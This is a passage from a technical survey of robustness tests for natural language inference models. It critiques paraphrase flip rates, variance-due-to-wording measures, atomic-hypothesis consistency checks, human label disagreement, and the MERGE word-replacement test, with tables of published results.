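| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 22 | 44 |

The researchers conclude that the model-written tests are generally easier than human-written ones and can't replace them, even for ranking models. On CondaQA, Llama ranked first on the human-written version and last on the model-written one.

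The evidence for a different ranking is weaker than it looks. The CondaQA percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 43 and 44 sets, so each has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and Llama's fall of 14.8 points could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the edits, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions too. On DROP, the models' F1 scores on the unedited questions were 17 to 24 points higher in the model-written version. For every model except Llama, this difference is close to the gain in consistency, so the higher consistency may come mainly from easier questions.

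Researchers often compare drops in accuracy between NLI tests with different writers. A smaller drop on a newer, model-written test could mean that NLI models have improved or that the edits are easier.

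## Paraphrases that should keep the answer, and doubts about the labels

Unlike edits that change the label, paraphrases test whether a model's prediction stays the same when only the wording changes. If two hypotheses mean the same thing, they have the same label with any given premise. A model that predicts "entailment" for one and "neutral" for the other has therefore made at least one mistake, even if nobody can say which label is right. This holds only if the paraphrase keeps the meaning.

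Researchers measure the effect of paraphrasing in three ways:

- They compare accuracy on the paraphrases with accuracy on the originals, which requires correct labels.
- They count how often the model's prediction flips, meaning that it differs from the prediction on the original. This requires no labels.
- They estimate how much of the variation in a model's correctness comes from the wording of a problem rather than from the problem itself.

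Accuracy can stay the same while many predictions flip. In a task with two labels, let x be the share of problems on which the model goes from right to wrong, and y the share on which it goes from wrong to right. Then:

drop = x − y

flip rate = x + y

A model that loses 5 percent of the problems and gains another 5 percent has a flip rate of 10 percent and no drop.

### Flips that hardly affect accuracy

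Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, paraphrased 2,400 test problems from the early RTE challenges, competitions in recognising textual entailment that predate SNLI. The problems have two labels, entailed and not entailed. The researchers built their test in four steps:

1. A language model wrote three paraphrases of every premise and every hypothesis, 14,400 sentences in all.
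2. A program discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, which left 2,449.
3. Crowd workers rated how well each paraphrase kept the meaning and marked ungrammatical ones. Only 1,350 passed.
4. The researchers matched these with the original problems and checked the labels by hand. They removed 52 of 1,178 pairs because the label might have changed.

The crowd workers therefore rejected 45 percent of the sentences they saw. Zgreabăn and colleagues cite a similar figure as the method's error rate, but that figure applies to the paraphrasing model's raw output, not the finished test.

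The 52 removed pairs had passed the check for similar meaning. If the label really changed in all of them, a perfect model would have changed its answer on 4 percent of the pairs.

The table shows the results for the remaining 1,126 pairs. The numbers of flips in each direction are calculated from the published percentages. GPT-3 was given a prompt without examples, and the other models were trained on MNLI.

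| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrased | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.0 | 54.7 | 82 | 90 | 15.3% |
| BiLSTM | 51.6 | 51.2 | 96 | 92 | 16.7% |
| BERT | 72.1 | 72.6 | 51 | 56 | 9.5% |
| RoBERTa | 83.8 | 82.6 | 52 | 38 | 8.0% |
| GPT-3 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 67 | 47 | 10.1% |

None of the five changes in accuracy is large enough to rule out chance. Even GPT-3's drop of 1.8 points is slightly less than twice its standard error. Yet every model changed its answer on at least 8 percent of the pairs, so most of the effect of paraphrasing doesn't show up in accuracy.

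RoBERTa changed its answer on 5.5 percent of the problems it had originally got right and on 20.9 percent of those it had got wrong. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 also changed their answers more often when both sentences were paraphrased than when only one was, by 4 to 5 percentage points.

A low flip rate alone doesn't show that a model is competent. The bag-of-words model was barely better than chance but kept its answer 85 percent of the time, and a model that always gives the same answer never flips.

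### Paraphrases that the model itself accepts

In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) used the tested model to check the paraphrases. For each of six models trained on MNLI, they kept only the problems that the model had answered correctly, then used the language model Flan-T5 to rephrase the hypotheses. They counted a paraphrase as equivalent if the tested model predicted that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. They collected five equivalent paraphrases of each hypothesis and paired each one with the original premise.

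On average, at least one of the five versions changed the model's answer for 12.9 percent of the MNLI problems and 16.5 percent of the SNLI problems. In the three rounds of ANLI, the figure was between 41 and 49 percent. DistilBART, a compressed version of BART, was less stable than BART on MNLI (16.8 against 12.4 percent), although its accuracy was only 3 points lower.

These percentages count a problem if any of its five paraphrases changed the answer, so they are not flip rates as Verma and colleagues use the term. RoBERTa's figure on MNLI was 11.6 percent. The flip rate per paraphrase would be 2.3 percent if only one of the five changed the answer each time, and 11.6 percent if all five did. RoBERTa's 5.5 percent on the RTE problems it had originally got right is within this range, so the two studies may have found about the same degree of instability.

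Arakelyan and colleagues also report that more than half of the changes led to the opposite label, but this depends on including every change away from neutral, which has no opposite. On MNLI, 13.4 percent of the entailments changed label, but only 2.8 percent became contradictions. Of the contradictions, 11.2 percent changed and 3.7 percent became entailments. Most changes from these two labels therefore ended at neutral.

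The method's main strength is that it exposes contradictions among the model's own predictions. The model predicts that the premise entails the hypothesis and that the hypothesis entails its paraphrase, but not that the premise entails the paraphrase. In formal logic, these predictions could not all be correct, whatever the sentences mean. In NLI, however, a hypothesis counts as entailed if it is most likely true given the premise. Two steps can each be likely enough to count as entailment while the combined step is not, so some of these contradictions may be defensible in borderline cases.

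Two people compared 100 of the rephrased hypotheses with the originals and judged 99 percent equivalent. Even a 1 percent error rate would matter, because each problem has five versions, so up to 5 percent of problems could include a faulty one.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, separated the effect of wording from the difficulty of a problem in two variants of NLI. In defeasible NLI, a model decides whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, when a woman throws a bowling ball, the hypothesis that she is getting a strike becomes less likely if the ball falls in the gutter first. In abductive NLI, the model chooses the better of two explanations for what happened between two events.

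Crowd workers wrote 7,782 accepted paraphrases of 1,000 problems, about eight for each. The paraphrases had to keep the label and fit the situation, but they could add small details. For example, a worker could replace "The man got a discount" with a sentence about saving 10 percent with a coupon.

Let θ be the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, and A its accuracy over all paraphrases. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and every problem has equal weight, the variance of the answers splits into two parts:

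A(1 − A) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]

E stands for the average over problems. Var(θ) is the variance between problems, which is large if the model finds some much harder than others. E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variance between different wordings of the same problem. The share due to wording is

E[θ(1 − θ)] / [A(1 − A)]

Srikanth and colleagues also report paraphrastic consistency, the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of a problem both right or both wrong:

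consistency = 1 − 2 × E[θ(1 − θ)]

Suppose that three models each answer five wordings of five problems and get 20 of the 25 right:

| Right answers for each problem | Accuracy | Variance between problems | Variance between wordings | Share due to wording | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 80% | 0.160 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 5, 5, 5, 4, 1 | 80% | 0.096 | 0.064 | 40% | 87% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 100% | 68% |

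The 40 percent in the middle row is a share of the variance in correctness, which depends on the right answers as well as the errors. It doesn't mean that wording caused two of the five errors, and we can't tell from it which errors a different wording would have prevented. The remaining share of the variance is the correlation ρ in the design effect formula, so a model that is insensitive to wording has a high ρ.

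The formula slightly overstates consistency on a small sample of paraphrases because it also pairs each paraphrase with itself. In the last row, two different wordings of a problem agree 60 percent of the time, not 68.

The next table shows the results on defeasible problems made from SNLI. The last column can be calculated from the other two. Srikanth and colleagues chose problems evenly across RoBERTa's confidence levels, so they reweighted the scores to match an ordinary test set.

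| Model | Accuracy on paraphrases | Consistency | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| BiLSTM | 60.4 | 74.2 | 54% |
| RoBERTa | 84.6 | 90.1 | 38% |
| DeBERTa | 80.5 | 84.1 | 51% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3 | 88.0 | 24% |

Wording accounts for a substantial part of the variation even in RoBERTa, the most accurate model. It accounts for the smallest share in GPT-3 Curie, a small version of GPT-3 that scores near chance. Consistency is therefore informative only alongside accuracy. An experiment with different amounts of training data supports this. RoBERTa was highly consistent after training on 5 percent of the data or less, because it gave the same answer to every problem, and it became less consistent as it learned the task.

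Annotation artefacts can't explain all of the inconsistency. Srikanth and colleagues trained a model on the new information alone, without the premise or hypothesis, and separated the problems it got right from those it got wrong. For the SNLI problems, RoBERTa's consistency was 91.4 percent in the first group and still only 84.0 percent in the second, where artefacts are less likely to help. For problems from another dataset, about social norms, RoBERTa's consistency was slightly higher in the second group.

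RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones in three of four datasets. The human versions differed more from the originals in vocabulary and grammar, so tests that use only machine-written paraphrases may underestimate how sensitive models are to wording. But the human versions were also less similar in meaning, so some of what the formula attributes to wording may come from added details that change how much a model has to infer.

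### When a synonym test is called a contrast set

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets*, Sanwal (2024) replaced verbs, adjectives and adverbs in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms from WordNet and corrected the new sentences by hand. ELECTRA-small, a compact fine-tuned encoder, scored 89.9 percent on the original problems and 72.5 percent on the edited ones.

Sanwal calls the edited problems a contrast set, but their labels are meant to stay the same, while most edits in the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues change the label. Ignoring an edit therefore helps a model on Sanwal's set but hurts it when the label changes, so the drops of 17.4 points on Sanwal's set and 15.0 points on BoolQ can have opposite causes despite their similar size. Training that makes a model less sensitive to wording could reduce the first drop and increase the second. Averaging the two drops,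 or ranking models across both tests, would have no clear meaning.

One of Sanwal's examples also shows how a synonym test can count correct answers as errors. The premise describes a woman painting stars on a picture of the American flag. The original hypothesis, "The woman is sewing", contradicts it, and the new one is "The woman is a tailor". A tailor can paint in her spare time, so the right label is now neutral, as ELECTRA predicted. Sanwal discusses this possibility but still presents the answer as an example of the model's difficulty with context. Without a count of such cases, we can't know how much of the 17.4-point drop comes from the model.

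### Breaking a hypothesis into parts

A model's answers can also conflict without any paraphrase. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, split hypotheses into atoms, short statements that each contain one piece of information. In one SNLI problem, a father and his daughter ride a lawn mower down a street. The hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand", a contradiction. Its atoms include:

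- There are two people. (Entailment)
- There are two people who are men. (Contradiction)
- The method of cutting grass is by hand. (Contradiction)

The labels of the atoms restrict the label of the whole hypothesis:

1. If the premise entails the hypothesis, it must entail every atom.
2. If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one atom.
3. If the hypothesis is neutral, at least one atom must be neutral, and the premise must not contradict any of them.

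The researchers used Llama 3 8B to split 1,000 SNLI hypotheses into 3,263 atoms. Six language models then labelled the full problems and the atoms. For each model, the test used only the atoms which that model classified as following from the hypothesis.

| Model | Accuracy on full problems | Consistent, all problems | Consistent when right | Consistent when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 59.8 |
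| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 | 80.9 | 85.9 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 46.9 |

All six models were less consistent when their answer to the full problem was wrong, so a conflict between that answer and the answers on the atoms is a sign that it may be wrong. But even when the models answered the full problem correctly, they broke the rules on 10 to 20 percent of the problems, so a right answer is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

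Some of these conflicts come from the method. Atoms like "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk" are unlike ordinary SNLI sentences. GPT-4o wrongly labeled this atom as not following from "The man is riding on the sidewalk", so the test left it out. The premise entailed all the remaining atoms, which made GPT-4o's answer of "neutral" look inconsistent. Srikanth and Rudinger examined 50 inconsistent answers by GPT-4o and found that six involved an atom the model had wrongly rejected.

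The second rule can also fail if the atoms are too small. If the premise is "Exactly one of the two children is asleep", the hypothesis "Both children are asleep" is a contradiction. But if the hypothesis is split into "The first child is asleep" and "The second child is asleep", both atoms are neutral, because the premise does not specify which child is asleep.

Methods differ greatly in how finely they divide hypotheses. Srikanth and Rudinger have more than three atoms per hypothesis, but *Atomic-SNLI* (2026), which splits the SNLI test set with a different model, finds only one atomic fact in 89.2 percent of the hypotheses. When a single atom restates the hypothesis, applying the rules amounts to asking the same question twice. Consistency scores from the two methods would not be comparable.

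### How much people disagree about labels

Accuracy is measured against the original labels, unlike flip rates and consistency checks, and people often disagree about NLI labels. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, describe two earlier projects that measured this disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowd workers label each of nearly 500 NLI problems and found that the disagreement was more than noise. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels per problem for about 1,500 problems each from SNLI, MNLI and abductive NLI. They chose problems on which the first few annotators had shown low agreement, and for most of these the disagreement persisted with 100 people.

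Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, report that the most common answer among the 100 people differs from the original label for 25 percent of the SNLI problems in ChaosNLI and 32 percent of the MNLI problems. These rates apply only to contested problems and would be much lower for a whole test set.

Annotators may disagree because somebody made a mistake or because a sentence has more than one reasonable reading. To separate the two, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 of the MNLI problems in ChaosNLI. The annotators could choose several labels and had to explain each one. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

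In one item, the premise is that newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Between them, the annotators first gave all three labels. The one who chose entailment and the one who chose contradiction later rejected their own explanations. Only neutral remained, because the premise gives the lowest price and not the highest.

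Under this definition, 129 of 878 labels (15 percent) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified their own errors in 188 of the 500 problems (37.6 percent). This larger figure probably includes cases where one annotator withdrew a label that another still defended.

After the researchers removed the errors, the problems still had 1.5 acceptable labels on average, so correcting mistakes does not leave every problem with a single right answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same annotations in a statistical model that separates the difficulty of a problem from lasting differences between annotators.

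### Language models on contested problems

Madaan and colleagues tested six language models from 2023 and 2024 on ChaosNLI. These were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The table gives their accuracy in percent, first against the original label and then against the most common answer of the 100 people. The last row shows how that most common answer would itself score.

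| Model | SNLI, original label | SNLI, majority label | MNLI, original label | MNLI, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.4 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.6 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.5 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.1 | 64.3 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64.9 | 67.8 | 60.2 | 67.0 |
| Most common answer of 100 people | 75 | 100 | 68 | 100 |

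On the contested MNLI problems, Llama 3.1 405B scored only 4 points less than the majority human answer would have scored against the original labels, though the model's answer still differed from the majority label about 30 percent of the time. A score of 64 percent would look like a serious failure to anyone who expected a perfect system to reach 100.

The larger models were most accurate on problems where nearly everyone agreed, and their accuracy fell as disagreement grew. Madaan and colleagues also examined 40 MNLI answers by Llama 3.1 405B that were marked wrong, and found some room for interpretation in all of them. In one, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The model chose neutral, as did 31 of the 100 people, while the other 69 chose contradiction.

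Madaan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that models assign to each label with the distribution of people's answers. Larger models came closer to people than smaller ones, but every model was further from the human distribution than two groups of people were from each other. The models therefore did not simply reproduce human uncertainty, even if many of their errors were on problems that people also found unclear.

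### How a paraphrase can cross a label boundary

Problems that annotators disagree about are risky to use in paraphrase tests, because a small change in wording can resolve an ambiguity in the original. For example, one MNLI premise in ChaosNLI is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's." The table shows the original hypothesis and two paraphrases made up for illustration.

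| Hypothesis | What it compares | Label |
|---|---|---|
| I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best. | Unclear | 66 people chose entailment, 32 neutral and 2 contradiction |
| I thought I would prefer working on Liddy's campaign. | Most naturally, Liddy's campaign with Bob's | Probably entailment |
| Of all the campaigns, I thought I would enjoy Liddy's most. | Liddy's campaign with every other campaign | Neutral |

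A person comparing either paraphrase with the original hypothesis might well accept it. But the two paraphrases have different meanings, and a model that answers "entailment" for the first and "neutral" for the second is right both times. A flip rate would count this as an inconsistency. The original MNLI label is neutral, so an accuracy test that copies it to both paraphrases would mark the correct "entailment" answer as wrong.

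The same thing can happen to premises. In an example from Verma and colleagues, the security costs of a summit are "expected to top $150 million" in the original and "will top $150 million" in the paraphrase. The hypothesis is only that the money will probably be spent, so the label stays the same. If the hypothesis were that the money will be spent, the paraphrase would entail it, but the original might not.

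Checks that compare only the old and new sentences can miss such shifts. Verma and colleagues also checked the label of each full problem, and Zgreabăn and colleagues scored whether their word replacements preserved the reasoning. But when people disagree about a problem's label, neither check can establish a single right one.

Models' flip rates can be roughly compared with how often people change their own judgments. In the second round of VariErr NLI, annotators no longer accepted 11 percent of their own explanations, although the wording had not changed. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 flipped a similar share of their predictions, 8 to 10 percent, on paraphrased RTE problems. The comparison is loose because the annotators worked on problems chosen for disagreement and had read other people's reasons before judging their own. A fairer comparison would give the same people both versions of each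 problem, some time apart, and count how often their labels changed.

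## Word replacements meant to leave the reasoning unchanged

A paraphrase has to keep the meaning of a sentence, and small shifts in meaning are easy to miss. Replacing a word with the same substitute in both the premise and the hypothesis avoids this problem, because the meaning can change as long as the relation between the two sentences stays the same. For example, "A small girl carries a girl" entails "There is a small girl", and "A small boy carries a boy" entails "There is a small boy" for the same reason.

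MERGE (Minimal Expression-Replacements GEneralization) generates such variants automatically. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, who first posted it in October 2025, conclude that NLI models generalise poorly even to these small changes. But accuracy is only about one point lower on the variants than on the original problems, so the conclusion depends on how evenly a model's errors are spread over the variants of each problem.

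### What earlier edits changed

Zgreabăn and colleagues argue that the low scores on earlier variant sets "cannot be attributed fully to" poor generalisation. They also blame unusual syntax and changes in word overlap. Paraphrasing one sentence changes how many words the premise and hypothesis share, and models use this overlap as a cue. The table shows how they classify the earlier tests.

| Test | Meaning | Reasoning | Syntax | Word overlap |
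|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glockner and colleagues, one-word replacements | Changed | Mixed | Kept | Changed |
| Kaushik and colleagues, crowd-edited SNLI | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Li and colleagues, changes of grammar | Mixed | Mixed | Changed | Changed |
| Verma and colleagues, paraphrases | Kept | Kept | Changed | Changed |
| Arakelyan and colleagues, paraphrases | Kept | Kept | Changed | Changed |
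| Srikanth and colleagues, paraphrases | Kept | Kept | Changed | Changed |
| Srikanth and Rudinger, atoms | Kept | Kept | Changed | Changed |
| MERGE | Changed | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Some entries are debatable. Splitting a hypothesis into atoms doesn't keep its meaning or reasoning the way a paraphrase does, because each atom contains only part of the hypothesis and can have a different label from the whole.

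The criticism applies best to paraphrase tests, which try to preserve the inference but change the syntax and word overlap as a side effect. Label-changing edits are meant to change the reasoning. A model that repeats its old answer after such an edit has missed a change that affects the correct answer, and a test that keeps the reasoning fixed cannot reveal this error.

### How MERGE makes a variant

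The replacement words come from masked language models, which learn to predict a hidden word from the words around it. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *Minimal Expression Replacement GEneralization test for NLI*, a talk given almost three months before the paper appeared, explain the method with the sentences about the girl:

1. The program looks for nouns, verbs and adjectives that occur in both sentences. Here these are "small" and "girl". "Carries" occurs only in the premise, so it stays.
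2. The program hides "girl" in each of the three places where it occurs, and the masked language models suggest words for each gap. The suggestions include "boy", "dog", "man", "old", "town" and "sibling".
3. A suggestion has to be at least as probable in the gap as "girl" and belong to the same word class, which rules out "old". It also can't be a word that already occurs in the problem.
4. The word has to fit all three gaps. In this example, only "boy" and "dog" appear in all three lists.
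5. The program puts the new word in every gap and copies the label of the seed. One variant pairs "A small dog carries a dog" with "There is a small dog", labelled entailment.

With several masked language models, the fourth step has a more exact form. Let Wⱼ(S, w) be the words that model j accepts in every place where the word w occurs in sentence S. The replacements for w in a problem with premise P and hypothesis H are then

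[W₁(P, w) ∪ … ∪ Wₙ(P, w)] ∩ [W₁(H, w) ∪ … ∪ Wₙ(H, w)]

The same model must accept a word everywhere it appears in a sentence, but different models may accept it for the premise and the hypothesis.

Zgreabăn and colleagues used two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and Electra, with 200 suggestions for each gap. The probability rule removed the most suggestions, between 76 and 97 percent depending on the model, word class and sentence. The word-class rule removed about half of the suggestions for adjectives but only 6 to 12 percent of those for nouns.

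The probability rule also affects which seeds remain. If the original word is one of the most likely in its position, few suggested replacements will be at least as probable, and the seed may not yield enough variants. MERGE therefore tends to keep seeds whose shared word is somewhat unexpected.

The filters don't guarantee the right label. In the earlier example with two poodles and a boy, the rule against repeated words would allow "dog" to replace "boy", because "dog" doesn't occur in the problem.

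### Seeds, sampling and quality

Every seed had to yield at least 20 variants, which excluded most of the SNLI test set:

| Word replaced | SNLI test problems that share such a word | Seeds kept | Average number of variants per seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 7,363 | 1,808 | 91 |
| Verb | 3,780 | 506 | 87 |
| Adjective | 1,067 | 259 | 78 |

These are 2,222 different seeds, since some seeds share words of more than one class. For each seed and word class, the program drew 20 variants at random, for a total of 51,460. Zgreabăn and colleagues repeated the draw ten times and averaged the scores, which reduces the effect of chance in the choice of variants but not in the choice of seeds. The revised version adds MNLI, with roughly 4,000 seeds from each of the matched and mismatched sets, judging from the percentages it reports.

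Two of the researchers rated variants from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how well the label still fitted, and counted a total of at least 9 as good. "A man driving while at a restaurant" passed with a 4 for fluency, but a variant about a man "wearing champagne in the air" did not. In an early check of 100 variants per word class, about 5 percent scored below 3 for the label, nearly all because of bad grammar. The exception was "The short player is tall", where the new word "short" had turned a neutral problem into a contradiction. BART, another language model, had supplied more of the bad variants, so the researchers removed its suggestions. In a new sample of 100, 91 variants were good. For the revised version, they rated 300 variants and found no changes to the reasoning.

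MERGE deliberately leaves annotation artefacts in place. Hypothesis-only classifiers score 57 percent on the SNLI variants and 51 percent on the MNLI variants, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Uneven labels account for part of the SNLI figure, since a model that always answered "entailment" would score 49 percent. The artefacts can help a model pass, but because they are still there, a failure is unlikely to result from their removal.

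### Results for fine-tuned models

The table shows results from the first version, which used only SNLI. The drop is the difference in sample accuracy between seeds and variants. The next column shows how far seed-variant accuracy is below seed accuracy if a model must get 18 of 20 variants right. The last column shows the correctness threshold at which these two accuracies are equal.

| Model | Seeds | Variants | Drop | Gap at a 90% threshold | Threshold with no gap |
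|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 89.6 | 88.9 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 59% |
| BERT-large | 87.2 | 87.4 | −0.2 | 4.5 | 47% |
| RoBERTa-base | 90.1 | 89.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 47% |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 59% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 92.1 | 90.7 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 58% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.9 | 91.0 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 54% |
| BART-base | 90.2 | 89.4 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 57% |
| BART-large | 91.9 | 90.5 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 55% |
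| GPT-2-large | 90.9 | 89.5 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 55% |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.5 | 89.1 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 58% |

On average, these models lost about one point, and BERT-large did slightly better on the variants than on the seeds. Zgreabăn and colleagues report that a paired t-test found the difference between seeds and variants statistically significant. If the test paired the scores of each model, it overstates the evidence, because all the models answered the same seeds, so their results are not independent.

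Stricter filters seem to reduce the drop. In the talk, where a replacement had to suit only one of the two sentences, BERT lost 1.5 points, RoBERTa 1.4 and BART 2.7. In the paper, where it had to suit both, the same models lost 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4 points. The difference in seeds may also have contributed, because the talk used about 4,500, twice as many as the paper.

GPT-2 and OPT, which process text from left to right, had the largest gaps at the 90 percent threshold, although their sample accuracy dropped no more than that of BART-large and DeBERTa-v3-base. OPT was more accurate than BERT-large on individual variants, but BERT-large solved slightly more seeds at that threshold, a difference that sample accuracy does not show.

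### Which replacements cause the most trouble?

Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that verbs are the hardest words to replace, followed by nouns and then adjectives. To compare two word classes fairly, they used only seeds that share words from both, such as an adjective and a noun. At high thresholds, the curves for ALBERT-XXL, the most accurate model on average, support this ranking on MNLI, but nouns were harder than verbs on SNLI. Adjectives were easier than either at these thresholds on all three test sets, but the SNLI comparison between verbs and adjectives used only 46 seeds, so each seed counts for more than two percentage points.

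The quality of the variants may also differ between word classes. A new verb often needs a different object or preposition from the old one. One variant that the researchers used to explain their ratings reads "Two workers are produced a building", where "produced" has replaced "climbing". Models' difficulty with verbs could therefore come from clumsy sentences as well as from a weakness in inference.

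Earlier researchers had worried that models would find variants easier if a related model had written them. MERGE allows a test of this, because BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and Electra appear both as sources of replacements and as fine-tuned NLI models. The researchers compared variants from four sources:

- the same model in the same size
- the same model in another size
- a single model with a different architecture
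- several models at once

Models scored consistently high on variants that came from the same model in the same size, but the other results don't fit the idea that models do better on variants from related models. At high thresholds, the lowest scores were on variants that came from several models, although these could include the tested model itself. The comparison covers only part of the data. In the first version, about 80 percent of the variants came from more than one model, and only 150 SNLI seeds had variants from all four sources.

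In another experiment, the researchers relaxed the filters. Variants with cleaner replacements were generally easier, but they found that the number of distinct variants affected the scores more than the other quality criteria did. They also scrambled the letters of the replacements to produce non-existent words. At very high thresholds, seed-variant accuracy was highest on these scrambled variants.

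One possible explanation is that a made-up word has few learned associations with any label, so swapping it for another changes little in the model's input. A real word such as "sleeping" has associations from the training data that can push the answer towards the wrong label. If so, the errors on ordinary variants would come from what the models have learned about particular words, not from the strangeness of the sentences. The result also shows that a model can be highly consistent on text that makes no sense, so consistency at a very high threshold doesn't by itself show good reasoning.

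### What changed between the versions

In the abstract of the first version, Zgreabăn and colleagues wrote that NLI models perform 4 to 20 percent worse on variants. Sample accuracies in the same version differ by at most 1.4 points for the ten models above, although a reader would probably take the abstract to mean a drop in accuracy. The lower figure fits the gaps of 4 to 9 points at the 90 percent threshold. The upper figure presumably comes from thresholds closer to 100 percent, where the gaps are larger.

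The revised version covers MNLI as well as SNLI and adds language models given a few solved examples in their prompts. It also describes the result differently, concluding that models "fail to generalize to more than around half of the variants". "Half" refers to the threshold above which seed-variant accuracy falls below seed accuracy, not to the share of variants that models get wrong. Even at the 90 percent threshold, the ten models in the table solved between 82 and 87 percent of the SNLI seeds.

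The standard for success also changed. In the first version it was 90 percent of variants correct, because about nine in ten had passed the quality check. The revised version counts a match at 100 percent as perfect generalisation, which makes no allowance for faulty variants.

### Do the results show poor generalisation?

A crossing point near 50 percent is what one would expect from a model that loses no accuracy at all. Let A be the seed-variant accuracy at a threshold of 50 percent. Let w be the wrong answers on seeds that the model solves at this threshold, and r the right answers on seeds that it doesn't solve, both as shares of all variants. If every seed has the same number of variants, then

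sample accuracy = A − w + r

If the occasional errors on solved seeds balance the occasional successes on unsolved ones, w equals r, and the seed-variant accuracy at the 50 percent threshold equals the sample accuracy. For a model without a drop, both equal the seed accuracy. Above that threshold, the curve must by arithmetic stay level or fall, so the position of the crossing point is weak evidence of how well a model generalises.

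The gap at higher thresholds is more informative. A model with 90 percent accuracy and independent errors would solve only 68 percent of the seeds at the 90 percent threshold, a gap of 22 points. The real gaps are 4 to 9 points, so the models treat variants of the same seed much more alike than they would if their errors were independent. Since seed accuracy equals seed-variant accuracy at the crossing point, the gap is also the share of seeds that a model solves at that threshold but not at the 90 percent threshold, which is about one in twenty for most of these models.

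In the revised version, Zgreabăn and colleagues report that models got 97 percent of the variants right for seeds they had answered correctly. For seeds answered wrongly, the reported figure is about 80 percent, which can hardly be an accuracy. With a seed accuracy of 90 percent, it would make the overall accuracy on variants 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 80 = 95 percent, well above the scores in the table. If 80 percent is the share of wrong answers, the total is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 20 = 89 percent, which is consistent with them.

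On that reading, replacements turn right answers wrong in 2.7 percent of all cases and wrong answers right in 2 percent, so accuracy would drop by 0.7 points and the flip rate would be 4.7 percent. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 changed their answers about twice as often on the paraphrased RTE problems. The two tests use different problems, but the comparison suggests that models handle swapped words better than new phrasing, as one would expect from the criticism of earlier tests.

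#### Odd variants and wrong labels

At a threshold of 100 percent, even rare difficulties have a large effect. Suppose 9 percent of the variants are odd, as in the sample of 100, and are spread at random over the seeds. About 85 percent of the seeds would then have at least one odd variant among their 20. A model that failed on one in ten odd variants would lose 17 percent of the seeds it would otherwise solve completely, or about 15 points, which would account for much of a 20-point gap. At the 90 percent threshold, the same failures would have almost no effect, because a model can miss two variants and still solve the seed.

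The gaps of 4 to 9 points are therefore better evidence of inconsistency than the larger ones at 100 percent. The smaller gaps might still have a simpler cause if odd variants cluster in certain seeds. The replacements are also about a third as frequent in general as the originals (about 0.5 lower on the Zipf scale, a logarithmic measure of word frequency), even though each one is at least as probable in its own sentence. Models may have had less chance to learn about such words. The results for scrambled words count against rarity as the whole explanation, because scrambled words aren't real words and so are even rarer than the replacements.

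Wrong labels on the seeds lower both scores equally, so they can't explain why a model succeeds on some variants of a seed and fails on others. The first version lists SNLI problems on which every tested model got every variant wrong, and the researchers disagree with the official label for most of them. In one, the premise is that a black dog is swimming with a ball in its mouth, and the hypothesis is that the dog finds the ball in the water and brings it back to its owner. The official label is entailment, but the researchers think it should be neutral. Since the variants inherit the label, a model that correctly answers "neutral" is marked wrong on the seed and all its variants.

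#### Which problems and models the results cover

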